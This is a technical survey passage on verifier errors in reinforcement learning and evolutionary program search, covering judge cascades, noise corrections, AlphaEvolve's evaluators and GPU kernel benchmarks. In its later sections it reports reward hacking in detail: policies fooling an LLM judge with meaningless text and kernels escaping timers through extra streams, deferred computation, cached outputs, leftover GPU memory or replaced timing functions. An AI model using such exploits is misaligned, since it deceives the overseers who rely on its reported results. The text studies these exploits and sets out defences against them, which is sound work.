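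*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with each kind of verifier and found that a strong judge matters much more when the answers are hard to verify. The paper attributes the smaller difference on DeepscaleR to its many plain numerical answers, which a rule can compare accurately.

### Accepting if either check passes, or only if both do

Let the rule accept a wrong answer with probability $a_1$ and reject a correct one with probability $b_1$, and let $a_2$ and $b_2$ be the same probabilities for the judge. Suppose that their errors are independent. A wrong answer gets through the cascade if the rule accepts it, or if the rule rejects it and the judge then accepts it. A correct answer fails only if both reject it. The cascade's error rates are therefore

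$$a = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,a_2, \qquad b = b_1 b_2$$

With $a_1$ = 1%, $b_1$ = 15% and $a_2 = b_2$ = 5%, false negatives fall from 15% to 0.75%, but false positives rise from 1% to 5.95%.

A designer who worries more about false positives can require both checks to pass and send only the accepted answers to the judge. The formulas then swap roles:

$$a = a_1 a_2, \qquad b = b_1 + (1-b_1)\,b_2$$

In the same example, false positives fall to 0.05% and false negatives rise to 19.25%. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, used this kind of double check with a training method that gives rare successes extra weight, so a single false positive does it serious harm.

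Rad and colleagues showed that, when error rates are constant, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $J = 1-a-b$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table applies this result to the example, for a problem the policy solves half the time and one it solves 5% of the time.

| An answer earns the reward if | False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Advantage gap, 50% correct | Advantage gap, 5% correct |
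|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is correct (perfect verifier) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| the rule accepts it | 1% | 15% | 0.84 | 1.70 | 3.78 |
| either check accepts it | 5.95% | 0.75% | 0.93 | 1.87 | 3.03 |
| both checks accept it | 0.05% | 19.25% | 0.81 | 1.64 | 4.08 |

Rechecking rejected answers gives the clearest signal of the three on the easier problem and the weakest on the hard one. When most answers are wrong, even a low false positive rate produces many wrong acceptances. If the policy can't solve a problem at all, 39% of groups of eight will contain at least one accepted wrong answer with rechecking, compared with 8% with the rule alone. A wrong answer that is the only one accepted in its group gets the largest possible advantage. False positives also seem to do more harm than $J$ suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that, at the same $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policies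 scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives.

The share of answers sent to the judge also changes during training. With these error rates, a cascade that rechecks rejected answers sends 95% of all answers to the judge when 5% are correct, and 32% when 80% are correct. The cascade therefore saves more computation as the policy improves, whereas stopping at the first failed test saves less.

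The rule and the judge tend to miss the same correct answers, because both can fail when an answer is in an unusual form. On DeepscaleR, the rule in Huang and colleagues' cascade missed 6.5% of correct answers and the judge alone missed 22.6%. If these errors were independent, the cascade would have missed 1.5%, but it missed 3.2%. On Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, it missed 9.7%, compared with the 3.4% expected from independent errors. Adding more judges may not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges amounted to only about two independent votes.

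### What constant error rates do to the reward

Suppose the error rates are the same for every answer and never change. A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. If $r^*$ is the true reward, 1 or 0, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

The errors therefore add $a$ to every expected reward and multiply the difference in reward between right and wrong answers by $1-a-b$. As long as that factor is positive, a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises accuracy.

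Cai and colleagues used this model to derive two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

which equals the true reward on average. With the rule's error rates from the example, an accepted answer gets 1.18 and a rejected one −0.01. The forward correction instead reweights the terms of the update and needs only the false negative rate. One such weighting gives $b$ to accepted answers and $b-1$ to rejected ones. A correct answer then gets $(1-b)b + b(b-1) = 0$ on average, and a wrong one gets $ab + (1-a)(b-1) = -(1-a-b)$. The direction of the expected update is right even though $a$ never enters the weights.

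The backward correction has less effect than it appears to under ordinary GRPO, because group normalisation cancels any shift or scaling applied to every reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, the correction only makes the update step larger, which Egashira and colleagues describe as effectively a change in learning rate.

That can still help if another part of the update has a fixed strength. Many trainers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that with such a penalty, noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning, because it weakens the reward but not the penalty. Estimating the error rates and correcting for them gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

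More compute doesn't reliably make up for errors in the rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the rewards of two small models training on school mathematics problems and increased the number of rollouts per problem. The models still did worse than when they were trained without the added errors.

Cai and colleagues added an appeal step to estimate the false negative rate during training. A small judge rechecks some of the rule's rejections, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. Rechecking only a sample is sensible if the judge is poor. On MATH-500, a standard benchmark, Cai and colleagues' rule had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If that verifier had rechecked every rejection, $J$ would have been 0.65 by the formulas above, compared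 with 0.90 for the rule alone.

A judge that poor can also distort the estimate. If half the answers are correct, it would overturn 21 rejections per 100 answers, although the rule had wrongly rejected only about five. Counting every reversal as an error by the rule would put the rule's false negative rate at 32% instead of 10.4%. Correcting for this requires measuring the judge's error rates on a sample of answers with trusted labels.

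### When the policy changes the error rates

The argument for constant rates fails if training changes $a$ or $b$. Let $s$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, so that the expected reward is $a + (1-a-b)s$. A small change in the policy then changes the reward by

$$d\,\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-a-b)\,ds + (1-s)\,da - s\,db$$

The policy can increase its reward by answering correctly more often, by writing wrong answers that the verifier accepts, or by putting its correct answers into a form that the verifier recognises. The last is harmless. With the cascade's error rates, on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, raising accuracy by one percentage point raises the expected reward by 0.93 points, and raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point raises it by 0.95. Fooling the judge therefore increases the reward about as much as solving the problem does, and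 it may be much easier to learn.

Huang and colleagues tried to improve their judge by training it on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. This raised its recall on the answers that the rule had rejected from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then trained a policy against the cascade with this judge. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy diverged from it and later fell steeply. The policy was submitting single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. Its best average score before the collapse was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from the rule alone.

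The same judge did more damage on science questions. The policy's score on a graduate-level test fell from 36.4% to 35.9%, whereas training with the rule alone raised it to 41.4%. A cascade with a different trained judge reached 45.0%, so the problem was the particular judge rather than rechecking rejected answers. The first judge was trained on a stronger model's ordinary attempts at problems, so it probably had little training in rejecting text that wasn't an answer at all.

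A judge can be exploitable even if no reward hacking appears during training. In a separate test, the original, untrained judge accepted meaningless symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find it.

They found that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to fool than judges that give a verdict directly, perhaps because text in the answer can steer the reasoning. They trained another policy against xVerify-3B, which gives direct verdicts, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. TinyV answers in one word, which may protect it too. But direct verdicts probably aren't enough on their own. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge gave only pass-or-fail rewards and 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed,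 mostly onto empty answers.

A filter that rejects empty, malformed or very long answers before they reach the judge would stop the crudest of these exploits with very little compute, but it wouldn't stop a well-formed wrong answer. The trainer can also track the share of the rule's rejections that the judge overturns, which requires no extra checks. If that share suddenly rises while the rule accepts fewer answers, the policy may be exploiting the judge. Any stronger check should go first to the overturned rejections, because the judge can add false positives only there.

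### Certifying the error rate for one stage at a time

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes measuring the errors again whenever the policy or the verifier changes. Its trainer uses a verdict directly if a confidence score is high. If the score is in a middle range, the trainer appeals to a second verifier until a fixed budget runs out. Otherwise it abstains, and the rollout has no effect on the update. An appealed verdict, whether an acceptance or a rejection, counts only if both verifiers agree, whereas in TinyV the judge can overturn a rejection.

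The thresholds come with a statistical guarantee, which the paper calls a certificate. Hu and colleagues list $m$ possible sets of thresholds in advance, run each on $n$ calibration rollouts and only then look at the true labels. Let $C$ be the share of verdicts that a set of thresholds uses, $R$ the share of those that are wrong, and $\rho$ the highest share of wrong verdicts that the designer will tolerate. A set qualifies only if

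$$C(R-\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3m/\delta)}{2n}} \le 0$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The square root is a safety margin for a limited sample, and it remains valid although each appeal leaves less budget for later ones. The trainer must also meet limits on coverage and on the number of appeals. If no set of thresholds qualifies, it uses no verdicts at all.

On GSM8K, a small policy trained this way reached 74.1% accuracy, against 70.5% when trained on every verdict and 72.4% with a noise correction. This method used 41% of the verdicts, and 7.0% of those were wrong, below the 8% limit. Verification cost 16% more than using the first verifier alone. Running the second verifier on everything cost 38% more and reached 73.5%, so targeting the appeals saved money but probably made little difference to accuracy.

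The guarantee needs a lot of labelled data when the error rate is close to the limit. With 20 sets of thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, certifying the 7.0% would take nearly 200,000 calibration rollouts, assuming the same coverage and error rate as in the main experiment. Even a set of thresholds that never used a wrong verdict would need about 3,300. A team with a few thousand trusted labels can realistically certify a set of thresholds only if its error rate is far below the limit.

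A certificate also doesn't remain valid under new conditions. When Hu and colleagues reused one on a different set of word problems, 10.7% of the verdicts used were wrong. Recalibrating on the new problems reduced this to 7.4%. On GSM8K, renewing the certificate for each new set of rollouts raised accuracy to 75.3% but required 1.47 times the basic amount of verification. The guarantee covers only the direction of the updates within each stage, so the quality of the final policy has to be tested separately.

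## Tests of rising cost in evolutionary search: AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for one very good program rather than training a policy. Evaluating a single program can take hours, so the system can run candidates through a series of tests that take increasing amounts of computing time, dropping the weak ones along the way. With plausible numbers, this cuts the computing time for evaluation by a factor of about 80. The main risk is that an early test rejects the best program, because checking the survivors more carefully can't recover it.

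### Scores that steer a search

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves programs in a loop. The system picks a program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and asks a language model to improve the code. An evaluator written by the user runs the new program and returns one or more scores. The program then goes into the database, where a high score makes it more likely to be used in later proposals. Among other results, the search found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from applying Strassen's 1969 method repeatedly.

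AlphaEvolve's scores never change the language model's weights, so the method falls somewhere between training and picking the best of 64 finished programs. A program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can seed many others, which can spread the exploit through the database. Deleting the affected programs and fixing the evaluator undoes most of the damage, whereas a trained policy would retain the learned behavior.

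AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues therefore consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. At that rate, 1,000 full evaluations would take 100,000 compute-hours, so there is good reason to fully evaluate only some candidates.

### The cascade and Google's three tiers

In AlphaEvolve's optional cascade, a new program first runs at a small scale to catch faulty code early. It then runs on sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and moves to the next set only if its results on all earlier sets are promising enough.

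Dropping a program because of a mediocre score on a small problem can lose one that would do very well on a large problem, a risk that stopping at a failed test doesn't carry. As long as every winner has to pass the last stage, the errors this adds are false negatives.

Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the company supplies the models, the database and the prompts, and customers build the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, part of the 2026 developer guide, divides that evaluator into three tiers:

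- Validation looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's core logic.
- Verification runs the program in isolation on unit and functional tests.
- Evaluation measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

A program that fails validation skips the other two tiers and gets a large fixed penalty, such as −1,000,000,000,000. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests −10,000 or −100,000 instead. The exact number hardly matters in a search, because AlphaEvolve ignores these programs. It would matter a lot in GRPO training, because one such penalty in a group would make the standard deviation so large that the other rollouts' advantages became almost identical.

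Google's advice on programs that run but give wrong results seems inconsistent. One page recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. Another, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, recommends making correctness a hard gate, as the main defence against candidates that game the score. A designer can do both by scoring every wrong program below every correct one. If speed scores range from 0 to 10, a wrong program could get −100 plus the share of tests it passes. A program that passes four of five tests would then score −99.2, which is above the −100 for one that passes none but below any correct program, however slow.

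The same page suggests keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes, with a cascade for anything longer. It says many users combine two measures, one that takes little compute to guide the search and one that takes more to confirm the winners. Novikov and colleagues did this for the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They scored candidates in a simulator based on past workloads, then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used and measured its effect after deployment. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. For a program used in running language models, they compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Only the final version went to human experts, who confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

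### What a cascade costs and what it loses

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and the evaluator has three stages, which take one second, one minute and one hour per candidate. The best tenth of the candidates in each of the first two stages advances to the next.

| Stage | Candidates | Time per candidate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 second | 0.3 hours |
| 2 | 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
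| 3 | 10 | 1 hour | 10 hours |

The cascade takes about 12 hours, while running the last stage on every candidate would take 1,000. If the best candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of the two earlier stages, it reaches the last stage with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

Keeping 200 candidates instead of 100 after the first cut adds only 1.7 hours, while keeping 20 instead of ten after the second adds ten hours. Losing the best candidate may not matter much if others are nearly as good. If each of the top three independently has an 81% chance of getting through, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time. But the losses won't be independent if the quick stage is biased against a whole type of program, such as those that are slow on small inputs and fast on large ones.

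A real search produces candidates one at a time, so it has to compare each with a threshold instead of ranking all 1,000 at once. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, tested such a cascade on programs that coordinate calls to a language model. Each candidate first ran on 20% of the tasks, and those that met a top-25% threshold ran on all of them. If a quarter of the candidates had passed, the cascade would have needed 40% to 45% of the task runs in a full evaluation. It needed about 55%, presumably because later candidates were better and more of them beat a threshold based on earlier ones. In one of the two search systems, the cascade needed 66% of the tokens used in a full evaluation, because better candidates tended to use more tokens per task.

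Early elimination can do more harm in an evolutionary search than in a one-off selection, because a discarded program has no descendants. One of AlphaEvolve's improvements to matrix multiplication took 15 successive changes to the code. If every intermediate version had had an 81% chance of surviving both cuts, the whole line would have survived with probability $0.81^{15}$, or about 4%. With a 99% chance at each cut, the probability would have been 74%. These figures are too pessimistic for a real search, which can propose a lost idea again or reach the same result by another route. AlphaEvolve's database is also designed to keep a varied set of programs, but this can't protect programs that are eliminated before they enter it.

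### When early scores predict the final ranking

Researchers have studied early elimination most closely for hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied successive halving, which trains every candidate for a short time, drops the worse half, trains the rest further and repeats until one is left.

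Their analysis gives a condition for trusting an early ranking. Let two candidates have final losses $\nu_1 < \nu_2$, and suppose that after $t$ steps each candidate's loss $\ell(t)$ is within $\gamma(t)$ of its final value. Then

$$\ell_2(t) - \ell_1(t) \ge (\nu_2 - \nu_1) - 2\gamma(t)$$

so the early order is certain to be right once $\gamma(t)$ is less than half the final gap. If the final error rates are 10% and 14%, the early ones must be within two points of them. Close competitors therefore need longer tests than candidates that are far apart. A slow starter is a candidate whose early loss is still far above its final one, and successive halving drops it if faster starters look better at the first cut. Without knowing how fast losses settle, as Jamieson and Talwalkar point out, one can never rule out that a poor-looking candidate would eventually win.

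The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An early test can be quite inaccurate and still rank candidates well, as long as it is wrong by about the same amount for all of them. If every candidate's early error rate is ten points too high, the ranking is still perfect. Luo and colleagues made use of this by running candidates on the same tasks. They replayed earlier searches with only 60 of 300 tasks for most candidates, and looked at pairs whose full scores differed by at most three points. When each candidate had separate random tasks, the estimated scores put 62.6% of these pairs in the right order. Without any extra task runs, using the same random tasks for all candidates raised this to 64.9%, and using shared tasks on which earlier candidates had often differed raised it to 73.2%.

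It's hard to know in advance how harsh the first cut should be. A fixed budget can cover many candidates briefly or a few for longer. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) hedge by running successive halving several times with different numbers of starting candidates. In their example, the harshest version starts 81 candidates with one epoch each (one pass through the training data) and keeps a third at each cut, until one candidate gets 81 epochs. The next three versions start with 27, nine and six candidates and have longer first rounds, and the last trains five candidates for all 81 epochs with no cuts. When they tuned a small image classifier, the version that started with 27 candidates did best and Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well. On two harder image datasets, the harshest version beat everything else.

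According to *DEHB* (2021), Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, so it can't fail badly even if early scores are useless. But only five of the 128 candidates in the example are completely safe from early cuts, so if slow starters are rare, Hyperband will probably still miss the best one.

The evidence on how often slow starters matter is mixed. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error rates of many standard learning methods change with more training data. About 14% of the curves had significant irregularities, such as error rising with more data. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best method from a group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when the curves crossed frequently.

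Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, found that discarding most candidates after very little training often did little harm. They trained 200 neural networks for one epoch each, then trained the best three for the full 100. This takes about 500 epochs instead of the 20,000 needed to train all 200 fully, and on most of their 17 datasets the final network was about as good. They studied only simple, fully connected networks, whose early progress may be unusually informative. A new algorithm is harder to judge early, because its first version may have a bug or badly chosen constants and score below a polished version of an old idea.

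A short pilot run can mislead a designer in the same way. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary search strategies at many budgets. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting seed was best with 40.

### What confirmation at the end can repair

A noisy score from a quick test produces false winners even if no program exploits it. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and the score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about 6.5 points too high on average. Running the top candidates again, on fresh data or for longer, removes this bias and takes only a few extra evaluations.

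Luo and colleagues measured the effect of such confirmation. Their method, EvalAlloc, uses a few well-chosen tasks during the search, then compares the candidates on more and more tasks until the finalists have run on all 300. The table gives average test scores on four benchmarks for two search systems. The figures in brackets show the amount of evaluation used, as a share of that needed to run every proposal on every task.

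| Method | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| No scores at all, last valid program wins | 50.4 (0%) | 59.1 (0%) |
| No scores during the search, successive halving at the end | 67.8 (22%) | 64.0 (23%) |
| Random half of the tasks | 69.1 (42%) | 68.9 (49%) |
| Cascade | 69.5 (47%) | 70.1 (56%) |
| All tasks for every candidate | 69.7 (84%) | 70.9 (99%) |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 (44%) | 72.3 (46%) |

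Each figure is an average of only three runs per benchmark, and runs often differed by several points, so the order of the last four rows is uncertain. The larger gaps are more reliable. Careful selection at the end made up for much of the weakness of a blind search, but it could only choose among programs the search had generated. Without the final confirmation, EvalAlloc's score on ShinkaEvolve fell from 70.8 to 69.1.

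In the blind search, successive halving could find good programs because the system had kept every candidate. A designer can likewise store the programs that a cascade rejects and retest a sample at the end. This may recover a good program, but not the improvements the search would have built on it.

Checking the winner only at the end also can't recover the effort spent on a false one. If a false winner takes the lead at candidate 200, many of the next 800 may be variations on it, and they may all fail the final check. It's better to run the demanding check whenever a new candidate takes the lead. If 1,000 scores arrived in random order, this would happen only seven or eight times on average. A search that improves steadily will have more new leaders, but probably still far fewer than 1,000.

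Confirmation also fails if the slower check has the same flaw as the quick one. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to delete. One candidate scored high by deleting nothing, because the evaluator didn't check how much it had kept. A longer run of the same benchmark would probably have confirmed the score, since a model with its full memory should do well on every question. The researchers fixed this by treating such output as invalid. Similarly, rerunning a program that fools a timer won't expose it if the timer stays the same.

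Policy training has no real equivalent of confirming the winner at the end of an evolutionary search, because by then every verdict from a low-compute check has already changed the weights. A full check at that point can only show that the policy is bad or help pick an earlier version. The full check therefore has to run during training, and perhaps often, as Egashira and colleagues found in their arithmetic experiments.

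## Correctness checks and timing in GPU kernel training: CUDA-L1

To reward faster programs, the verifier has to time each rollout as well as check its output. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to speed up GPU programs and timed each candidate for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU. Even so, 82 of the 250 programs in an early run looked fast only because the timer missed part of their work. Most of the exploits that researchers have found in this field relied on small shortcuts in the verifier, such as timing a program repeatedly on the same input. Removing these shortcuts usually takes far less computation than the timing does.

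### Compile, compare, then time

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor and performs one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers often write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Much of the research uses *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's set of 250 operations written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The policy has to replace PyTorch's code for an operation with faster code that gives the same output.

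The verifier first compiles the candidate. It then runs the candidate and the PyTorch reference on a few random inputs and compares the outputs, allowing a small tolerance for rounding. Candidates that pass go on to timing, and the usual reward is the speed-up

$$r = \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{candidate}}}$$

A program that doesn't compile or gives a wrong output earns 0.

Skipping the timing for failed programs saves time without changing any reward, because they would earn 0 at any speed. Like stopping at the first failed test, it saves less as the policy improves. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026), training raised the share of first attempts that were correct from 43.7% to 77.0%. If each correct program needed 30 minutes of timing, the timing for 100 attempts would take about 22 GPU-hours before training and 39 after.

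*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that compiling also takes time, at least a minute per kernel. In its evolutionary search, language models predicted which candidates in each batch of eight contained errors, and only the best four went to the GPU. Among kernels for ordinary forward computation, this raised the share of tested kernels that were valid from 55–70% to 80–85%. But if about five of every eight candidates were valid before filtering, only about three of those five reached the GPU. Losing the other two does little harm in a search, but giving them a reward of 0 in training would penalise correct programs.

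### Half an hour per candidate

Li and colleagues first posted CUDA-L1 in July 2025. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on kernels that worked, then trained it with a version of GRPO that used speed-up as the reward. They also put earlier programs and their scores into later prompts so that the policy could compare fast solutions with slow ones.

Timings of the same program varied a lot, especially on shared GPUs, even ones that seemed nearly idle, so the team reserved a whole GPU for each candidate. In each round, it ran the reference and the candidate in random order, because the second program benefits from a GPU that is already warm. Measurement lasted thirty minutes, enough for tens of thousands to a million rounds, depending on the kernel. The team split the results into seven buckets and discarded the measurement if the bucket averages disagreed too much. Otherwise, the reward was the median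 of the seven averages, rounded towards 1, so 1.118 became 1.11.

At that rate, timing a group of eight correct programs takes four GPU-hours, and a single pass through 250 tasks takes 1,000. Repeated timing reduces random error, but it does not correct a false reading that a program produces in every round.

An early abstract of CUDA-L1 gives an average speed-up of 17.7 times on KernelBench, while the detailed results table gives 3.12, with a median of 1.42. The team also reports that the timing exploit in its first implementation produced an apparent average of 18. The 17.7 figure is suspiciously close to that, so 3.12 is more believable. The policy had trained on the same 250 tasks, so neither figure measures how well it would do on new ones.

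### How programs escaped the timer

A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench's timer recorded only the start and end of the main stream. In 82 of the 250 cases, the policy's program put work on other streams, and the timer stopped before that work had finished. If the other 168 programs had an average speedup of about 3.1, these 82 would have needed an average of nearly 50 to bring the overall average to 18.

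Another exploit delayed the calculation until after timing had stopped. The program returned a placeholder object, and the calculation ran only when the verifier compared that object with the reference. The comparison succeeded because the answer was correct. Users on GitHub noticed the problem before the team did.

The policy also learned to shrink the task. It could rewrite the code that set sizes such as the number of examples in a batch, and a smaller batch takes less time. The prompt now forbids this, but Li and colleagues found that instructions alone were not enough to stop the timing exploit, and they are probably not enough to stop this one either. A verifier that sets the sizes itself doesn't depend on the policy following instructions.

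Some programs stored their results and returned them again when a later input had the same memory address. This cache belonged to the program under test, unlike a trainer's cache of verdicts. GPU software routinely reuses addresses for new data, so the stored output was usually wrong, and a comparison with the reference should have caught it. In a few cases, however, the stored output was within the tolerance.

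According to METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), KernelBench accepted outputs within 0.01 of the reference. If the task is to average 262,144 random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{262{,}144}$, or about 0.002, so the correct answer is almost always within 0.01 of zero. A program that always returned zero would pass on all of 1,000 random inputs more than 99.9% of the time.

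METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 of the 250 tasks, some because their outputs were all smaller than the tolerance and others because their outputs barely changed from one input to the next. It kept some tasks by varying the spread of the random inputs or the weights of the network, so that a stored answer would no longer pass.

CUDA-L1 isn't an isolated case. *Kevin* (2025), another reinforcement-learning run on CUDA kernels, also reports that reward hacking was prevalent.

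### An accident of leftover memory

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search for fast kernels that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced on 20 February 2025. The company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, but the median speed-up was 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the search at least matched PyTorch. The advertised speed-ups therefore came from a few extreme results, which are also the most likely to reflect timing errors or exploits.

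A Twitter user who tested the kernels found a problem with the checking. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana AI had apologised by 24 February. The company blamed a memory exploit in the evaluation code that had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

METR had published an example of how this can happen six days before Sakana's announcement. One of its own results was far too fast. The verifier had run the reference first, which left the correct answer in GPU memory. When the candidate allocated memory for its output, PyTorch reused the block that held the answer without clearing it, so the output was correct before the candidate had computed anything.

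Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among the common exploits. It can happen by accident, when a bug stops a kernel from writing its output. A kernel that does nothing runs faster than any real improvement, so a search that selects for speed will favour such a bug.

The damage can also continue after the search ends. Sakana AI released about 30,000 kernels from its runs, over 17,000 of which had passed its correctness check, and suggested using them to train other models. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to filter this archive before using it for comparison. For each of 59 problems, it reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct and, if that kernel gamed the task, rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Training on the unfiltered archive could be risky, since the Countdown-Code models learned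 to hack from a small share of their worked examples.

### Testing on one shape

Random inputs are quick to generate, so testing with very few of them saves little time and misses errors. Li and colleagues used 1,000 per candidate after finding the usual five insufficient. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes a test on five random inputs 95% of the time, but passes a test on 1,000 less than 0.01% of the time. If the candidate and the reference each take 10 milliseconds per input, running both on 1,000 inputs takes 20 seconds, or about 1% of the half hour spent on timing.

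Even 1,000 random inputs can fail to expose a shortcut if they all have the same shape. KernelBench tests each task on inputs of a single shape. One task uses softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. With that task's input shape, the list has only one entry, so its share is always 1 and the final output is the same for every input. Lange and colleagues found a kernel that exploited this and appeared to run 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its output was correct for every input of that shape, so testing more of them would not have exposed it.

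In another kind of flawed task, the speed-up is real but the reference is wasteful. For example, the PyTorch reference for multiplying by a diagonal matrix treats it as a full matrix, even though nearly all its entries are zero. A kernel that only scales each row ran 51 times as fast. One of Sakana AI's largest original claims was a 57-fold speed-up on the same operation.

Lange and colleagues flagged nearly 90 of the 200 KernelBench tasks they examined, mostly because the tasks' reference implementations were inefficient. When they excluded the flagged tasks, the average speed-up of their own improved search fell from 3.13 to 1.49. CUDA-L1's average of 3.12 comes from the full set of tasks, so it might shrink by a similar amount if the flagged tasks were excluded.

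Their replacement benchmark tests each kernel on several shapes, which also shows whether a speed-up carries over from one shape to another. For two simple operations, kernels tuned for one shape lost some of their advantage on others, but they kept it for a more complex block of a neural network. Whether a shape-specific kernel counts as an error depends on the purpose. A company that only runs one shape may be happy with a kernel that works on nothing else, but a policy trained to write general-purpose kernels shouldn't earn full reward for it.

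The Stanford lab made the opposite repair by enlarging many tasks. Dozens of them had run for only microseconds, so the time needed to launch a kernel hid most differences in speed. The lab aimed for run times of 1 to 15 milliseconds. One simple operation now takes about 530 times as long, but that is only 7 milliseconds, so 100 runs still take less than a second.

### What NVIDIA's benchmark found and blocked

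*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) gives the most detailed count of these exploits. The benchmark, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, has 235 problems taken from recent AI models. Lin, Modi and colleagues ran language-model agents on every problem to produce strong baseline kernels, and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluation.

| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Main defence |
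|---|---|---|
| Calculating in lower precision than the task requires | 259 (6.4%) | Tighter tolerances |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 (3.3%) | Confirming that those functions are unchanged |
| Running work on a stream that the timer misses | 100 (2.5%) | Banning extra streams |
| Returning a stored output | 67 (1.6%) | A fresh copy of the input at a new address for every run |
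| Others | 29 (0.7%) | Several, including counting active threads |

These agents weren't trained on the benchmark's reward, so a policy in training could use the most effective exploit much more often than they did.

Whether lower precision counts as an exploit is partly a matter of definition. Some tasks don't need all 32 bits of each number, and the benchmark allows fewer if the output still meets a tight tolerance. The other exploits in the table are harder to defend as misunderstandings, although some could begin as accidents. In one case, a program recorded its GPU instructions to replay them later. The recording pass calculated a correct output, so the program passed the correctness check. But a mismatch between streams left the recording empty, so the timed replays did no work.

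That program passed because the verifier checked the answer in one run and measured the time in another. There is some reason to keep the two steps separate, since comparing outputs inside the timed section would add to the measured time. The verifier can do this within a single run by stopping the clock before it compares the output.

Checking every timed run isn't necessary either. Suppose a program does the work in some timed runs and skips it in the rest, which gives it an apparent speed-up of $S$. It must still be doing the work in a share $1/S$ of the runs. If the verifier picks $m$ timed runs at random and checks their outputs, the chance that it picks only honest ones is about

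$$P = S^{-m}$$

Five checks miss the exploit 0.4% of the time when the apparent speed-up is 3, but 62% of the time when it is 1.1. Reducing the miss rate at 1.1 to below 5% takes 32 checks. The program must not be able to detect which runs will count.

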